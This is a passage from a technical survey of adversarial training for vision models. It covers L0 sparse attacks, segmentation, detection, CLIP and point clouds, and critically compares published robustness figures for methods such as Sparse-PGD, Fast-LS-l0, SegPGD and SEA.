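The change to each pixel is large as well. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the resulting error in a linear prediction. Let m be the network's margin, meaning its score for the correct class minus the highest other score, and let v be the change to a single pixel whose gradient is g. Then

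$$|\Delta m - g \cdot v| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

where C is the number of colour channels and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes over that pixel's range. Shrinking ε in L-infinity training makes the linear approximation more accurate everywhere. Under an L0 limit, even a budget of one pixel permits a jump from black to white, so a smaller budget doesn't reduce this error for any single pixel.

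### How Sparse-PGD searches

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, separates the two decisions an attacker has to make. It writes the perturbation as

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

where p holds a new value for every pixel, m is a mask of zeros and ones that selects the pixels to change, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Once the pixels are fixed, their values only have to stay within the valid range. Sparse-PGD therefore updates them with the same sign step as L-infinity PGD:

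$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p L)\big)$$

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack keeps a continuous score s for each pixel and updates the scores instead:

$$s \leftarrow s + \beta\,\frac{\nabla_s L}{\|\nabla_s L\|_2}$$

The mask contains the k pixels with the highest scores. Suppose k is 2 and four pixels score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.4, so the attack changes the first two. If an update moves the scores to 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4, the third pixel replaces the second, but a smaller update would have left the mask unchanged. Because the mask can easily get stuck in this way, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores if the mask stays the same for three steps.

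The attack has two versions. The projected version updates values only at the pixels currently in the mask. The unprojected version updates values at every pixel, so any pixel that enters the mask later will already have an updated value.

An ablation indicates how much an L0 attack's strength depends on its search for pixel locations. Zhong and Liu attacked a network trained with Fast-EG-l1, the Euclidean L1 method. PGD0, an earlier attack that takes ordinary gradient steps and projects onto the L0 set, left 49.4% of images correctly classified. Splitting the perturbation into values and a mask weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding the random redraws lowered it to 18.1%.

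For testing, Zhong and Liu combine both versions with Sparse-RS, a random search that swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if it makes the attack more successful. Sparse-RS needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. They call the combination Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) and count an image as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks.

### What twenty-step training achieves

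Zhong and Liu trained networks in two ways, both using twenty steps of Sparse-PGD per batch. sAT is ordinary adversarial training. sTRADES uses the TRADES loss, which combines the error on clean images with a penalty for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked version. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels, and includes networks trained with PGD0.

| Training method | Clean | Under PGD0 | Under Sparse-PGD, projected | Under Sparse-RS | Under sAA |
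|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

All four networks are much more accurate under their own training attack than under Sparse-RS. The sAT network loses about 40 points of accuracy when the attacker stops using gradients. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, but the network keeps too much robustness to count as collapsed. The networks trained with PGD0 look more like collapsed ones, with accuracy above 55% under the training attack and below 5% under sAA. These are final accuracies, so they don't show whether the networks lost their robustness suddenly or never had it.

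L0 training does not always cause masking. On a traffic-sign dataset, with 600 pixels changed in each 224-by-224 image, an sAT network scored 88.6% under projected Sparse-PGD and 88.4% under Sparse-RS.

The CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the training setup. Zhong and Liu trained with 120 pixels, six times the test budget. When they trained sTRADES with the test budget, robust accuracy was only 34.0%. They also chose between the projected and unprojected versions at random for each batch, which gave 61.7%, compared with 41.5% for the projected version alone and 39.4% for the unprojected version alone. A network trained against only one search method probably learns to defeat that method, much as an FGSM-trained network learns to defeat FGSM. Zhong and Liu describe sAT as relatively unstable even with twenty steps.

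### One step instead of twenty

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) reduced the training attack to a single step. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under sAA with 20 pixels from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES, so the choice of loss affects whether one-step training fails completely.

The update rule helps explain why a single step is so weak. Sparse-PGD starts with random pixel values and random scores, and the gradient for each pixel's score depends on the pixel's current value. If that value helps the network classify the image correctly, the score falls, even if the opposite value would have fooled the network. A twenty-step attack can correct the value and return to the pixel later, but a one-step attack must use its first ranking of the pixels.

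Zhong and colleagues trained models with one-step sAT, allowing the attack to change up to 20, 40 or 120 pixels, and robust accuracy ended at 0.0% each time. The models classified training images more accurately under the one-step attack than without it. Every run started the attack from random noise, which prevents or delays collapse in other norms but did not here.

### The interpolation test

Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step attack's perturbation and tested the networks at each strength to find out what the attack was missing. Strength 0 is the clean image, and strength 1 is the full one-step attack with 20 pixels.

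| Strength | Trained with 20 pixels | Trained with 40 pixels | Trained with 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.1 | 69.8% | 63.1% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% | 64.3% | 24.5% |
| 0.3 | 73.7% | 70.9% | 29.4% |
| 0.4 | 80.4% | 79.8% | 41.5% |
| 0.6 | 88.0% | 87.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 90.2% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 1 | 90.4% | 89.6% | 67.6% |
| Under sAA instead | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

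Zhong and colleagues conclude that this kind of scaling finds no successful attack. That is slightly too strong, because the first network's accuracy falls by 8.4 points at a strength of 0.2, so at least 8.4% of images go from right to wrong. But sAA removes all 77.5 points of clean accuracy, so almost all of the errors it finds must lie elsewhere.

Shortening the perturbation hardly helps to find the errors in the L0 case, unlike in boundary distortion, where a shorter step in the same direction finds them. Zhong and colleagues also report that successful sAA perturbations differ from the one-step perturbations in many coordinates. They conclude that the main problem with the one-step attack is its choice of pixels rather than the magnitudes of its changes.

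The evidence that the attack chooses the wrong pixels is suggestive but incomplete. Scaling multiplies every colour change by the same factor, so it doesn't test most of the other colours the same 20 pixels could take. Searching all their possible colours with the locations fixed would be a more direct test. A large distance between two perturbations also doesn't prove that either uses bad locations, since many different sets of pixels might fool the same network. According to Zhong and colleagues, a larger training budget partly corrects the poor choice of locations, but one-step sAT still scored 0.0% with 120 pixels.

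Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* support the location explanation but suggest that it is too narrow. On images that the attack has not yet broken, the paper takes each pixel not yet in the attack and compares the improvement the gradient predicts from changing it with the true improvement. A rank correlation of 1 between the two would mean that the gradient orders the pixels perfectly, and a negative correlation means that it tends to rank less useful pixels higher.

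| Twelve CIFAR-10 networks | Rank correlation for locations | How often the gradient picks the best of eight extreme colours |
|---|---|---|
| Nine trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 26% to 36% |
| Trained without attacks | 0.00 | 23% |
| sAT | −0.24 | 13% |
| sTRADES | −0.17 | 11% |

On the two L0-trained networks, the gradient's ranking of pixels is thus partly reversed, as one would expect if training against Sparse-PGD had led the networks to direct the attack towards harmless locations. But the gradient also does no better than chance (12.5%) at choosing a pixel's colour, so it is a poor guide to values as well as locations. Both networks were trained with twenty steps, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about the one-step collapse, where the problem could easily be worse.

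### Remedies borrowed from other norms

If the problem is which pixels the attack picks, remedies that adjust step length should not help much. Zhong and colleagues report that GradAlign, ATTA and adaptive step sizes are ineffective or insufficient under an L0 limit. GradAlign keeps gradients similar at neighbouring points, but an L0 perturbation can move a pixel across its full range, and similar gradients nearby are weak evidence about the gradient at the far end. Adaptive step sizes change how far the attack moves, not which pixels it picks. However, the paper's comparison of remedies does not include adaptive step sizes, so the finding is less well supported for them than for the other two.

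Zhong and colleagues' own method, described below, uses N-FGSM's strong starting noise along with two changes to the loss.

### Is this catastrophic overfitting?

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* defines catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack used for training, and one-step sAT fits this definition. The network trained with a 20-pixel perturbation budget has 90.4% accuracy under the one-step attack, which is higher than its accuracy on clean images, but 0.0% under sAA.

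In L0 training, Zhong and colleagues saw clean accuracy fluctuate dramatically throughout, even in the final phase, when weight updates are small. They did not see the abrupt switch that marks an L-infinity collapse, during which clean accuracy hardly changes. With 120 pixels allowed to change, the finished network classified only 32.5% of clean images correctly.

The name "catastrophic overfitting" therefore fits the end state but not how training gets there. Without a sudden drop, a network that lost its robustness is hard to distinguish from one that never had any. The L0 result is solid evidence that one-step training can produce complete gradient masking in a very different threat model, but much weaker evidence that the process is the same.

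### How far the training gradient can jump

The fluctuations led Zhong and colleagues to study how smoothly the adversarial loss changes as the weights change. Their main lemma compares the training gradient at two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst-case perturbations of the same image for each set:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$$

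The constant L_θ limits how fast the network's outputs change with the weights, while L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the outputs' weight gradients change with the weights and with the input, respectively. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term shrinks to zero, but the other two need not.

A tiny weight update can change which perturbation gives the highest loss. Suppose that changing pixels in the top left of an image gives a loss of 2.00 and changing pixels in the bottom right gives 1.99. If an update lowers the first loss to 1.98 and leaves the second at 1.99, the second perturbation becomes the worst, and the next gradient comes from a noticeably different image. The further apart the two perturbations are, the more the gradient may jump.

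The greatest possible distance for CIFAR-10 is easy to calculate at the budgets that Zhong and colleagues compare. Every colour value stays between 0 and 1, so two perturbations of the same image can differ by at most 1 in any coordinate.

- The L0 training budget of 120 pixels covers 360 colour values. Two perturbations with no pixels in common differ in up to 720 values, which gives an L2 distance of √720, or 26.8.
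- Two perturbations within an L1 budget of 24 differ by at most 48 in total. The L2 distance is greatest when 48 values each differ by 1, which gives √48, or 6.9.
- With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can differ by 16/255, which gives (16/255)√3072, or 3.5.
- With an L2 budget of 0.5, the distance is at most twice the radius, or 1.0.

Zhong and colleagues write that the bound is significantly larger for L0, whichever norm is used to measure the distance. The same reasoning gives the following values in three norms.

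| Training budget | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 360 colour values | 720 | 26.8 | 1 |
| L1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 | 1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| L2, 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 | 1 |

The claim holds for the L1 and L2 distances, but three of the budgets tie under the L-infinity distance. The paper's appendix also mistakenly gives 24 for the L1 budget. That is the size of one perturbation, while the appendix's formula for the distance between two perturbations gives 48. Correcting this brings L1 closer to L0 but doesn't change the order.

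A bigger reservation is that these are upper bounds on an upper bound. They show how large a jump could be, but actual worst-case perturbations may lie much closer together. The bound can be quite loose because the lemma's last term, 4L_θ, remains even when the worst perturbation stays the same, although the true gradient would then change continuously. The ranking also depends on the budget, since the L0 distance is at most √120 (11.0) with 20 training pixels but at most √6 (2.4) with one.

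### Curvature across the norms

Zhong and colleagues then measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights by estimating the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A large eigenvalue means that the loss bends sharply along some direction. The eigenvalues grew with the training budget under L0, and even with a budget of one pixel they were larger than in networks trained under L1, L2 or L-infinity limits.

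Zhong and colleagues plotted the loss while moving the weights by up to 0.05 along each of the two directions in which the loss curves most. The loss rose to about 60 in the one-pixel L0 case but stayed close to 1 in the L-infinity case.

The one-pixel result fits poorly with the lemma. With one pixel, the largest possible L2 distance between perturbations is 2.4, compared with 6.9 for L1 and 3.5 for L-infinity. If distance alone determined smoothness, the L0 loss would have been smoother than the other two. Other features of L0 training, such as the large change to each pixel, must also contribute to the curvature.

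The four networks were also trained with different methods. The L0 network used one-step sAT, which collapsed at all three larger budgets, whereas the L1 network used Fast-EG-l1 and the L-infinity network used GradAlign, which are both designed to prevent collapse. Part of the difference in curvature may therefore come from how stable the training methods are. Collapse could itself increase the curvature. Measuring the eigenvalues repeatedly during one run would show whether the curvature rises before or after collapse.

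Zhong and colleagues also report that twenty-step training collapses without early stopping, which here means halting the attack as soon as it fools the network, not ending training early. Using more steps therefore does not by itself prevent collapse in L0 training, just as ten steps did not prevent it in L1 training with SLIDE. Zhong and colleagues connect the collapse to a rougher loss, because an attack that continues after its first success can reach more extreme perturbations.

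But switching off early stopping changes the training examples as well as the smoothness of the loss. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, whether or not the loss improves, and occasionally redraws its mask at random. If it continues after fooling the network, it could move from a successful perturbation to a weaker one and return that instead. The result shows that roughness and collapse occur together, but not which causes the other, or whether the altered attack causes both.

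### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues' three-part remedy, Fast-LS-l0, comes closer to a causal test because most of it changes the loss without changing the one-step attack.

Soft labels are training targets that give the correct class a probability below 1 instead of the usual 1. Fast-LS-l0 takes them from self-adaptive training, a method that builds each image's target partly from the network's earlier predictions. Another lemma in the paper bounds how fast the loss itself can change with the weights, in proportion to the total label probability of the classes whose predicted probability rises. That total can be 1 with an ordinary label, but it is always below 1 with a soft label that gives every class some probability, because predicted probabilities add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together.

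This guarantee improves the worst-case limit by only about 2% when the label gives 0.8 to the correct class and divides the rest equally among nine others, because the total can still reach about 0.98.

The second ingredient is a loss that mixes clean and attacked inputs. In its simplest form, with a weight w between 0 and 1, it is

$$(1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

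The clean part contains no worst-case perturbation, so it cannot jump when that perturbation changes. The part of the lemma's bound that depends on distance shrinks by a factor of w. Finally, Fast-LS-l0 adds random noise to the image, as N-FGSM does.

The results on CIFAR-10 under sAA are:

| Training method | Attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 1 | 0.0% |
| Mixed loss alone | 1 | 2.6% |
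| Soft labels from self-adaptive training | 1 | 29.3% |
| sTRADES | 1 | 31.0% |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 63.0% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 61.7% |
| Best twenty-step network | 20 | 65.5% |

Fast-LS-l0 comes within 2.5 points of the best twenty-step network and slightly outperforms plain twenty-step sTRADES, which is a large practical gain. A one-step attack can therefore train a robust network even though it chooses pixels poorly, so choosing pixels poorly is not enough to cause collapse.

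The ablation gives less support to the specific mechanism in the lemma. The mixed loss, the component that directly shrinks the distance term, achieves almost nothing by itself. Soft labels help far more, although their guaranteed effect on smoothness may be tiny. One-step sTRADES fits this pattern because its penalty compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image, which acts as a kind of soft target. Self-adaptive training is also known to improve generalisation, so some of the gain may have little to do with the shape of the loss. The components evidently reinforce one another, since neither partial version gets even halfway to 63.0%.

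Stronger test attacks may lower the figures a little. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces GRS, which uses gradients to propose pixel swaps but keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. On a sample of 2,000 test images, GRS reduced the twenty-step sTRADES network's accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 61.3% under sAA. A variant of GRS that used about as much computation as sAA reduced it to 55.3%. When GRS accepted every swap, as Sparse-PGD does, accuracy under attack rose to 87.2%, so checking the true loss matters greatly when gradients are misleading. The experiments do not include Fast-LS-l0, whose 63.0% accuracy could fall similarly.

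### Rows and patches

Physical attacks often use a sticker or a faulty row of display pixels instead of scattered dots. *FocusBranch* describes a patch attack as one that changes few pixels, all close together. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* is an early example of training that searches for the best position and content for the patch, unlike work that placed patches at a fixed or random position. Later attacks cover more shapes. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces one that can target individual colour values, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

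Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to rows and patches by scoring each possible position of the shape and expanding the chosen positions into a pixel mask. They again trained CIFAR-10 networks with sTRADES and twenty steps.

| Trained against | Tested against | Under Sparse-RS | Under Sparse-PGD, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 20 scattered pixels | 61.8% | 84.6% |
| 3 × 3 patches | Two 3 × 3 patches | 77.5% | 72.8% |
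| 5 × 5 patches | One 5 × 5 patch | 72.9% | 56.0% |

For patches, the gradient attack remains stronger than random search after training, so there is little sign of the masking that appears with scattered pixels. The location explanation could plausibly account for this, because a single 5 × 5 patch has only 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient for a position also combines information from 25 pixels, which may make it more reliable. Robustness to scattered pixels carried over poorly to patches, and the network trained on scattered pixels scored only 26.7% against a 5 × 5 patch. All of this training used twenty steps. Repeating it with one step would test the location explanation where finding a good position is much easier.

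## Semantic segmentation and other vision tasks

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. A crop of 473 by 473 pixels, a common training size, needs 223,729 classifications instead of one. Several segmentation networks trained with two or three attack steps turned out to have almost no robustness. The published experiments don't show whether these networks lost it suddenly or never had it.

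Researchers score segmentation by pixel accuracy, the share of pixels classified correctly, and by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that belong to the class or received its label. It then averages these scores, giving every class equal weight. If an image has 100 bird pixels and the network labels 120 pixels as bird, 80 of them correctly, the score for birds is 80/(100 + 120 − 80), or 57%.

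### How misclassified pixels stall an attack

An attack on a segmentation network usually maximises the average loss over all pixels. It can raise this average without causing new errors, by increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) show in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that under the usual cross-entropy loss, the most badly misclassified pixels influence the gradient most.

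An example with two pixels and two classes shows the problem. Let p be the probability that the network gives to a pixel's correct class, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the pixel is classified correctly. Pixel A is already misclassified, with p = 0.1 and z = −2.20. Pixel B is classified correctly, with p = 0.8 and z = 1.39. As z falls, the loss grows at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B.

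Suppose raising one input value lowers z by 1.5 at A and raises it by 1.5 at B, while lowering the value does the reverse. The attack raises the value because A has the larger weight.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| After a step that follows the total loss | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1 |
| After a step that follows only correct pixels | 0.33 | 0.47 | 2 |

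The ordinary step makes B safer. It also raises A's weight to 0.98 and cuts B's to 0.05, so the next step goes the same way.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, found that misclassified pixels do dominate the total loss during attacks on real networks. Their attack splits the loss into two parts:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{\text{correct}} L_j \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{\text{wrong}} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

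H and W are the image's height and width, t is the current step and T is the number of steps. In a three-step attack, misclassified pixels get a weight of 0, then 1/6, then 1/3. The first step ignores A and leaves both pixels misclassified. Ignoring misclassified pixels at every step would be risky, because they can become correctly classified again. In the example, A's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.33, and a 50% longer step would have corrected it.

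### Three-step training on half-clean batches

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) made the first comprehensive attempt at adversarial training for semantic segmentation in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. They used three PGD steps of size 0.01 within an L-infinity radius of 0.03 (about 8/255) and left half the images in each batch clean. Their method, DDC-AT, trains a network with a main branch and an auxiliary branch. Clean pixels whose predicted class the attack would change go to the auxiliary branch, and all other pixels go to the main branch. As training makes the pixels in the auxiliary branch more stable, they move to the main branch. The finished network uses only the main branch.

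On PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes and a background class, a PSPNet network trained this way reached 76.0% mIoU on clean images and 75.6% under a two-step attack. Two steps of 0.01 can't reach the edge of the allowed box, so that attack is weaker than the one used in training. Four steps reduced the score to 47.9% and six to 33.8%. Xu and colleagues reported that 10 or 20 steps changed the score by at most another 2.5 points. But when Gu and colleagues attacked the released network, they measured 19.03% after 20 steps and 10.51% after 100.

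Xu and colleagues' results already showed a sign of gradient masking. When they computed a two-step attack on a different network and transferred it to the DDC-AT PSPNet, mIoU fell to 61.5%. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should do at least as much damage as a transferred one, but the direct two-step attack reduced mIoU by 14 points less. With four or six steps, the direct attack was stronger, as expected.

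Gu and colleagues trained networks with SegPGD and with ordinary PGD, using the same radius and half-clean batches for both. Their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, depend heavily on the length of the test attack. All figures are mIoU in percent.

| Training attack | Under PGD-10 | Under PGD-20 | Under PGD-40 | Under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 28.79 | 17.30 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
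| SegPGD, 3 steps | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

Three-step training looks slightly better than seven-step training under PGD-10. Under PGD-100, however, three-step PGD training provides almost no robustness, while both seven-step networks lose at most about four points. The same pattern is much milder on PASCAL VOC, where three-step PGD training falls from 20.04% under PGD-10 to 13.89% under PGD-100.

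There is much less evidence about one-step training. Gu and colleagues write that it works poorly for segmentation because one-step attacks make the model misclassify too few pixels, but their main experiments train with three or seven steps.

### What stronger attacks found

Croce and colleagues built SEA, an ensemble of three attacks that reduce the influence of misclassified pixels. Two of the attacks ignore these pixels, and one of those two also gives rare classes extra weight. The third replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, whose gradient vanishes as p approaches zero. In the two-pixel example, this replacement reduces A's influence from 4.5 times B's to about 1.7 times. That isn't enough to reverse the step, but the replacement would reverse it if A's probability were 0.01 instead of 0.1.

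Each attack takes 300 steps. It starts with twice the allowed radius, then reduces this to 1.5 times and finally to the allowed radius itself, which helps when the search gets stuck. SEA reduced the DDC-AT network's pixel accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255 and 0.2% at 2/255.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, then combined ten attacks and counted only the most successful one on each image. They tested released networks and also trained their own, raising the share of attacked images in each batch from half to all. The table gives the pixel accuracy of PSPNet at a radius of about 8/255.

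| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.85% | 0.00% | 93.09% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT, half attacked | 91.42% | 0.00% | 92.80% | 0.01% |
| PGD, half attacked | 91.23% | 0.51% | 92.52% | 0.03% |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 88.19% | 0.19% | 91.77% | 0.01% |
| PGD, all attacked | 79.26% | 39.25% | 83.83% | 51.45% |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.12% | 46.15% | 83.32% | 69.84% |

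The share of attacked images thus mattered more than the choice between PGD and SegPGD. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on half-clean batches can learn ordinary features from the clean images and handle the attacked ones by recognising the traces of a short attack, though these experiments don't test this.

The results varied widely between attacks, which also points to gradient masking. On Cityscapes, one of the ten attacks reduced an undefended DeepLabv3 network to 8.97% pixel accuracy but left its DDC-AT version at 83.37%. Another reduced the DDC-AT version to 0.63%, so training had made the network resist one search method while leaving adversarial examples that another could easily find.

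Background pixels inflate the results for fully attacked batches, at least on PASCAL VOC. They make up 74% of the pixels in that dataset, so a network that labeled every pixel as background would score 74% under any attack. When Halmosi and colleagues left out background pixels, the PGD-trained PSPNet scored 40.59% on clean images and 8.15% under attack. This network segments poorly and is slightly robust, unlike a collapsed network, which has normal clean accuracy.

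### Two steps or five

The clearest evidence that too few attack steps can ruin segmentation training comes from networks that Croce and colleagues trained. They used UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, and trained only on attacked images at a radius of 4/255. The backbone started as either an ordinary ImageNet classifier or a classifier already trained to resist attacks. The attacked column gives pixel accuracy under SEA at 4/255.

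| Dataset | Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4% | 0.4% |
| ADE20K | Robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0% | 45.9% |
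| ADE20K | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0% | 52.2% |

ADE20K is a harder dataset with 150 object classes. On both datasets, two-step training from an ordinary backbone can leave the network with almost no robustness, and either a robust backbone or three more attack steps prevents this. The ADE20K network trained this way scored only 0.8% at a radius of 1/255, a quarter of its training radius. Croce and colleagues point out that 50 epochs of two-step training are enough to produce robust ImageNet classifiers, so segmentation seems to need a better training attack.

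The step size, for which Croce and colleagues list a single value of 0.01, or about 64% of the radius, helps explain why. Two steps of that size differ little from FGSM unless many gradient signs change between them, so the training attack may have been close to a one-step attack on a task where even 20 steps can be too few.

The comparison also changes the number of steps without shortening them. In image classification, He and colleagues found that extra steps did not prevent collapse when each step was at least three quarters of the radius. Here the steps were slightly shorter than that, and increasing their number from two to five raised accuracy from 2.6% to 86.7%. So extra steps can help by themselves, at least when segmentation training starts from an ordinary backbone.

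SEA relies only on gradients, so it could overestimate the robustness of a network that masks them. Croce and colleagues consider masking unlikely after adversarial training, but it does happen in catastrophic overfitting. Their results at larger radii are reassuring, because accuracy in the 300-epoch two-step run fell from 86.5% at 4/255 to 44.1% at 8/255 and 4.6% at 12/255, as expected if gradients still lead to successful attacks.

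### Collapsed, or never robust?

DDC-AT shows two of the three signs of catastrophic overfitting. Xu and colleagues tracked the share of clean pixels whose predicted class changed under the training attack, and it gradually approached zero. The network therefore learned to resist the training attack almost completely, yet SEA reduces its accuracy to zero. The third sign is a sudden fall in accuracy under a strong attack, but nobody measured that accuracy during training. The gradual improvement against the training attack also differs from the sudden jump that marks an FGSM collapse.

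Croce and colleagues report accuracy only on clean images and under strong attacks, which makes their failed two-step runs harder to classify. Their PASCAL VOC network trained entirely on attacked images but matched the 93.4% clean accuracy of a network trained without attacks. It had probably learned to resist the two-step attack, since it is unlikely to have learned the task so well from images that kept fooling it.

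The effect of training length fits poorly with a typical collapse. More epochs usually give an image classifier more time to collapse, but here the 300-epoch run was robust and the 50-epoch run was not. The shorter run may never have become robust, or both runs may have lost robustness and only the longer one recovered it. Testing both runs with a two-step attack and with SEA after each epoch would show which happened.

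A low score can also reflect a real but partial loss of robustness. Halmosi and colleagues found that Croce and colleagues' smaller five-step network had an mIoU of 32.79% under attack when computed over all images together, but only 13.20% when computed for each image and then averaged. The scores differ because attacks tend to erase small objects from the network's prediction and spare large ones. Suppose one image has a bird of 900 pixels and another has a bird of 100, and an attack erases only the small one. The combined score for birds is 900/1,000, or 90%, while the average of the two images is 50%.

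Newer work has focused on better training attacks. *FSPGD* (2025) attacks the network's internal features instead of its final outputs, and reports that training on the resulting examples gives competitive or better robustness. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report improved robustness in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. Their attack starts with pixels that the network classifies with low confidence, then spreads the perturbation to more confident ones. Neither result shows whether the earlier failures were sudden. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which compares published results for adversarially trained segmentation networks, concludes that training helps to some extent but leaves a significant gap.

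### Object detection

An object detector locates and classifies objects, so its loss combines classification errors with errors in the position of the box around each object. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduced MTD, an early adversarial training method that treats classification and localisation as separate tasks. For each object, the training attack maximises whichever of the two losses is larger.

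Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-evaluated MTD and two later methods, CWAT and AARD, on PASCAL VOC at a radius of 8/255. Earlier tests had used FGSM, or PGD with a step size equal to the radius. Li and colleagues used 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the radius. The table gives average precision for the SSD detector, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

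| Training method | Clean | Under attack on the classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 |

Changing only the attack's step size reduced AARD's score from the reported 41.5 to 0.7. A collapsed classifier also resists long steps and fails against short ones, but the cause here is probably specific to AARD. It uses an extra network to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, and Li and colleagues found that this network recognises only large perturbations, so several small updates evade it. They tested the released AARD detector after training, so their results don't show that it was ever robust. The other three methods are weak but have not collapsed.

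A robust backbone helps in detection, as it does in segmentation. Li and colleagues combined one with free training, a different optimiser and a lower learning rate for the backbone. For Faster R-CNN, a more modern detector, this raised the score under the same attack from 19.0 to 32.2 and clean precision from 58.5 to 69.7. Free training at 8/255 evidently left these detectors with considerable robustness, although it can collapse at large radii in image classification.

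### Image-text encoders, point clouds and speech

CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the names of possible classes. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes an earlier method, TeCoA, that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet with PGD while keeping the text representations fixed. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes an alternative, PMG-AFT, and tests it at a perturbation radius of 1/255. PMG-AFT's accuracy declined somewhat from PGD-10 to AutoAttack but remained above TeCoA's. The original CLIP, which had no adversarial training, fell from 17.38% to 1.74%, so a large gap between a weak attack and a strong one can appear without catastrophic overfitting. These tests provide little evidence about larger radii, where one-step training of image classifiers usually fails.

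*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) identifies a problem in adversarial prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors that replace CLIP's hand-written text prompts. Tuning makes the model more robust on the training classes, but this robustness carries over poorly to new classes. The paper calls this "robust generalization overfitting". It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness fails against stronger attacks.

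A point cloud represents a shape as a set of points in three-dimensional space. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) reports one-step L2 training of PointNet, a network that classifies point clouds, on a mix of clean and attacked examples. The table shows error rates.

| Test attack | Without adversarial training | With one-step training |
|---|---|---|
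| One step | 39.8% | 7.3% |
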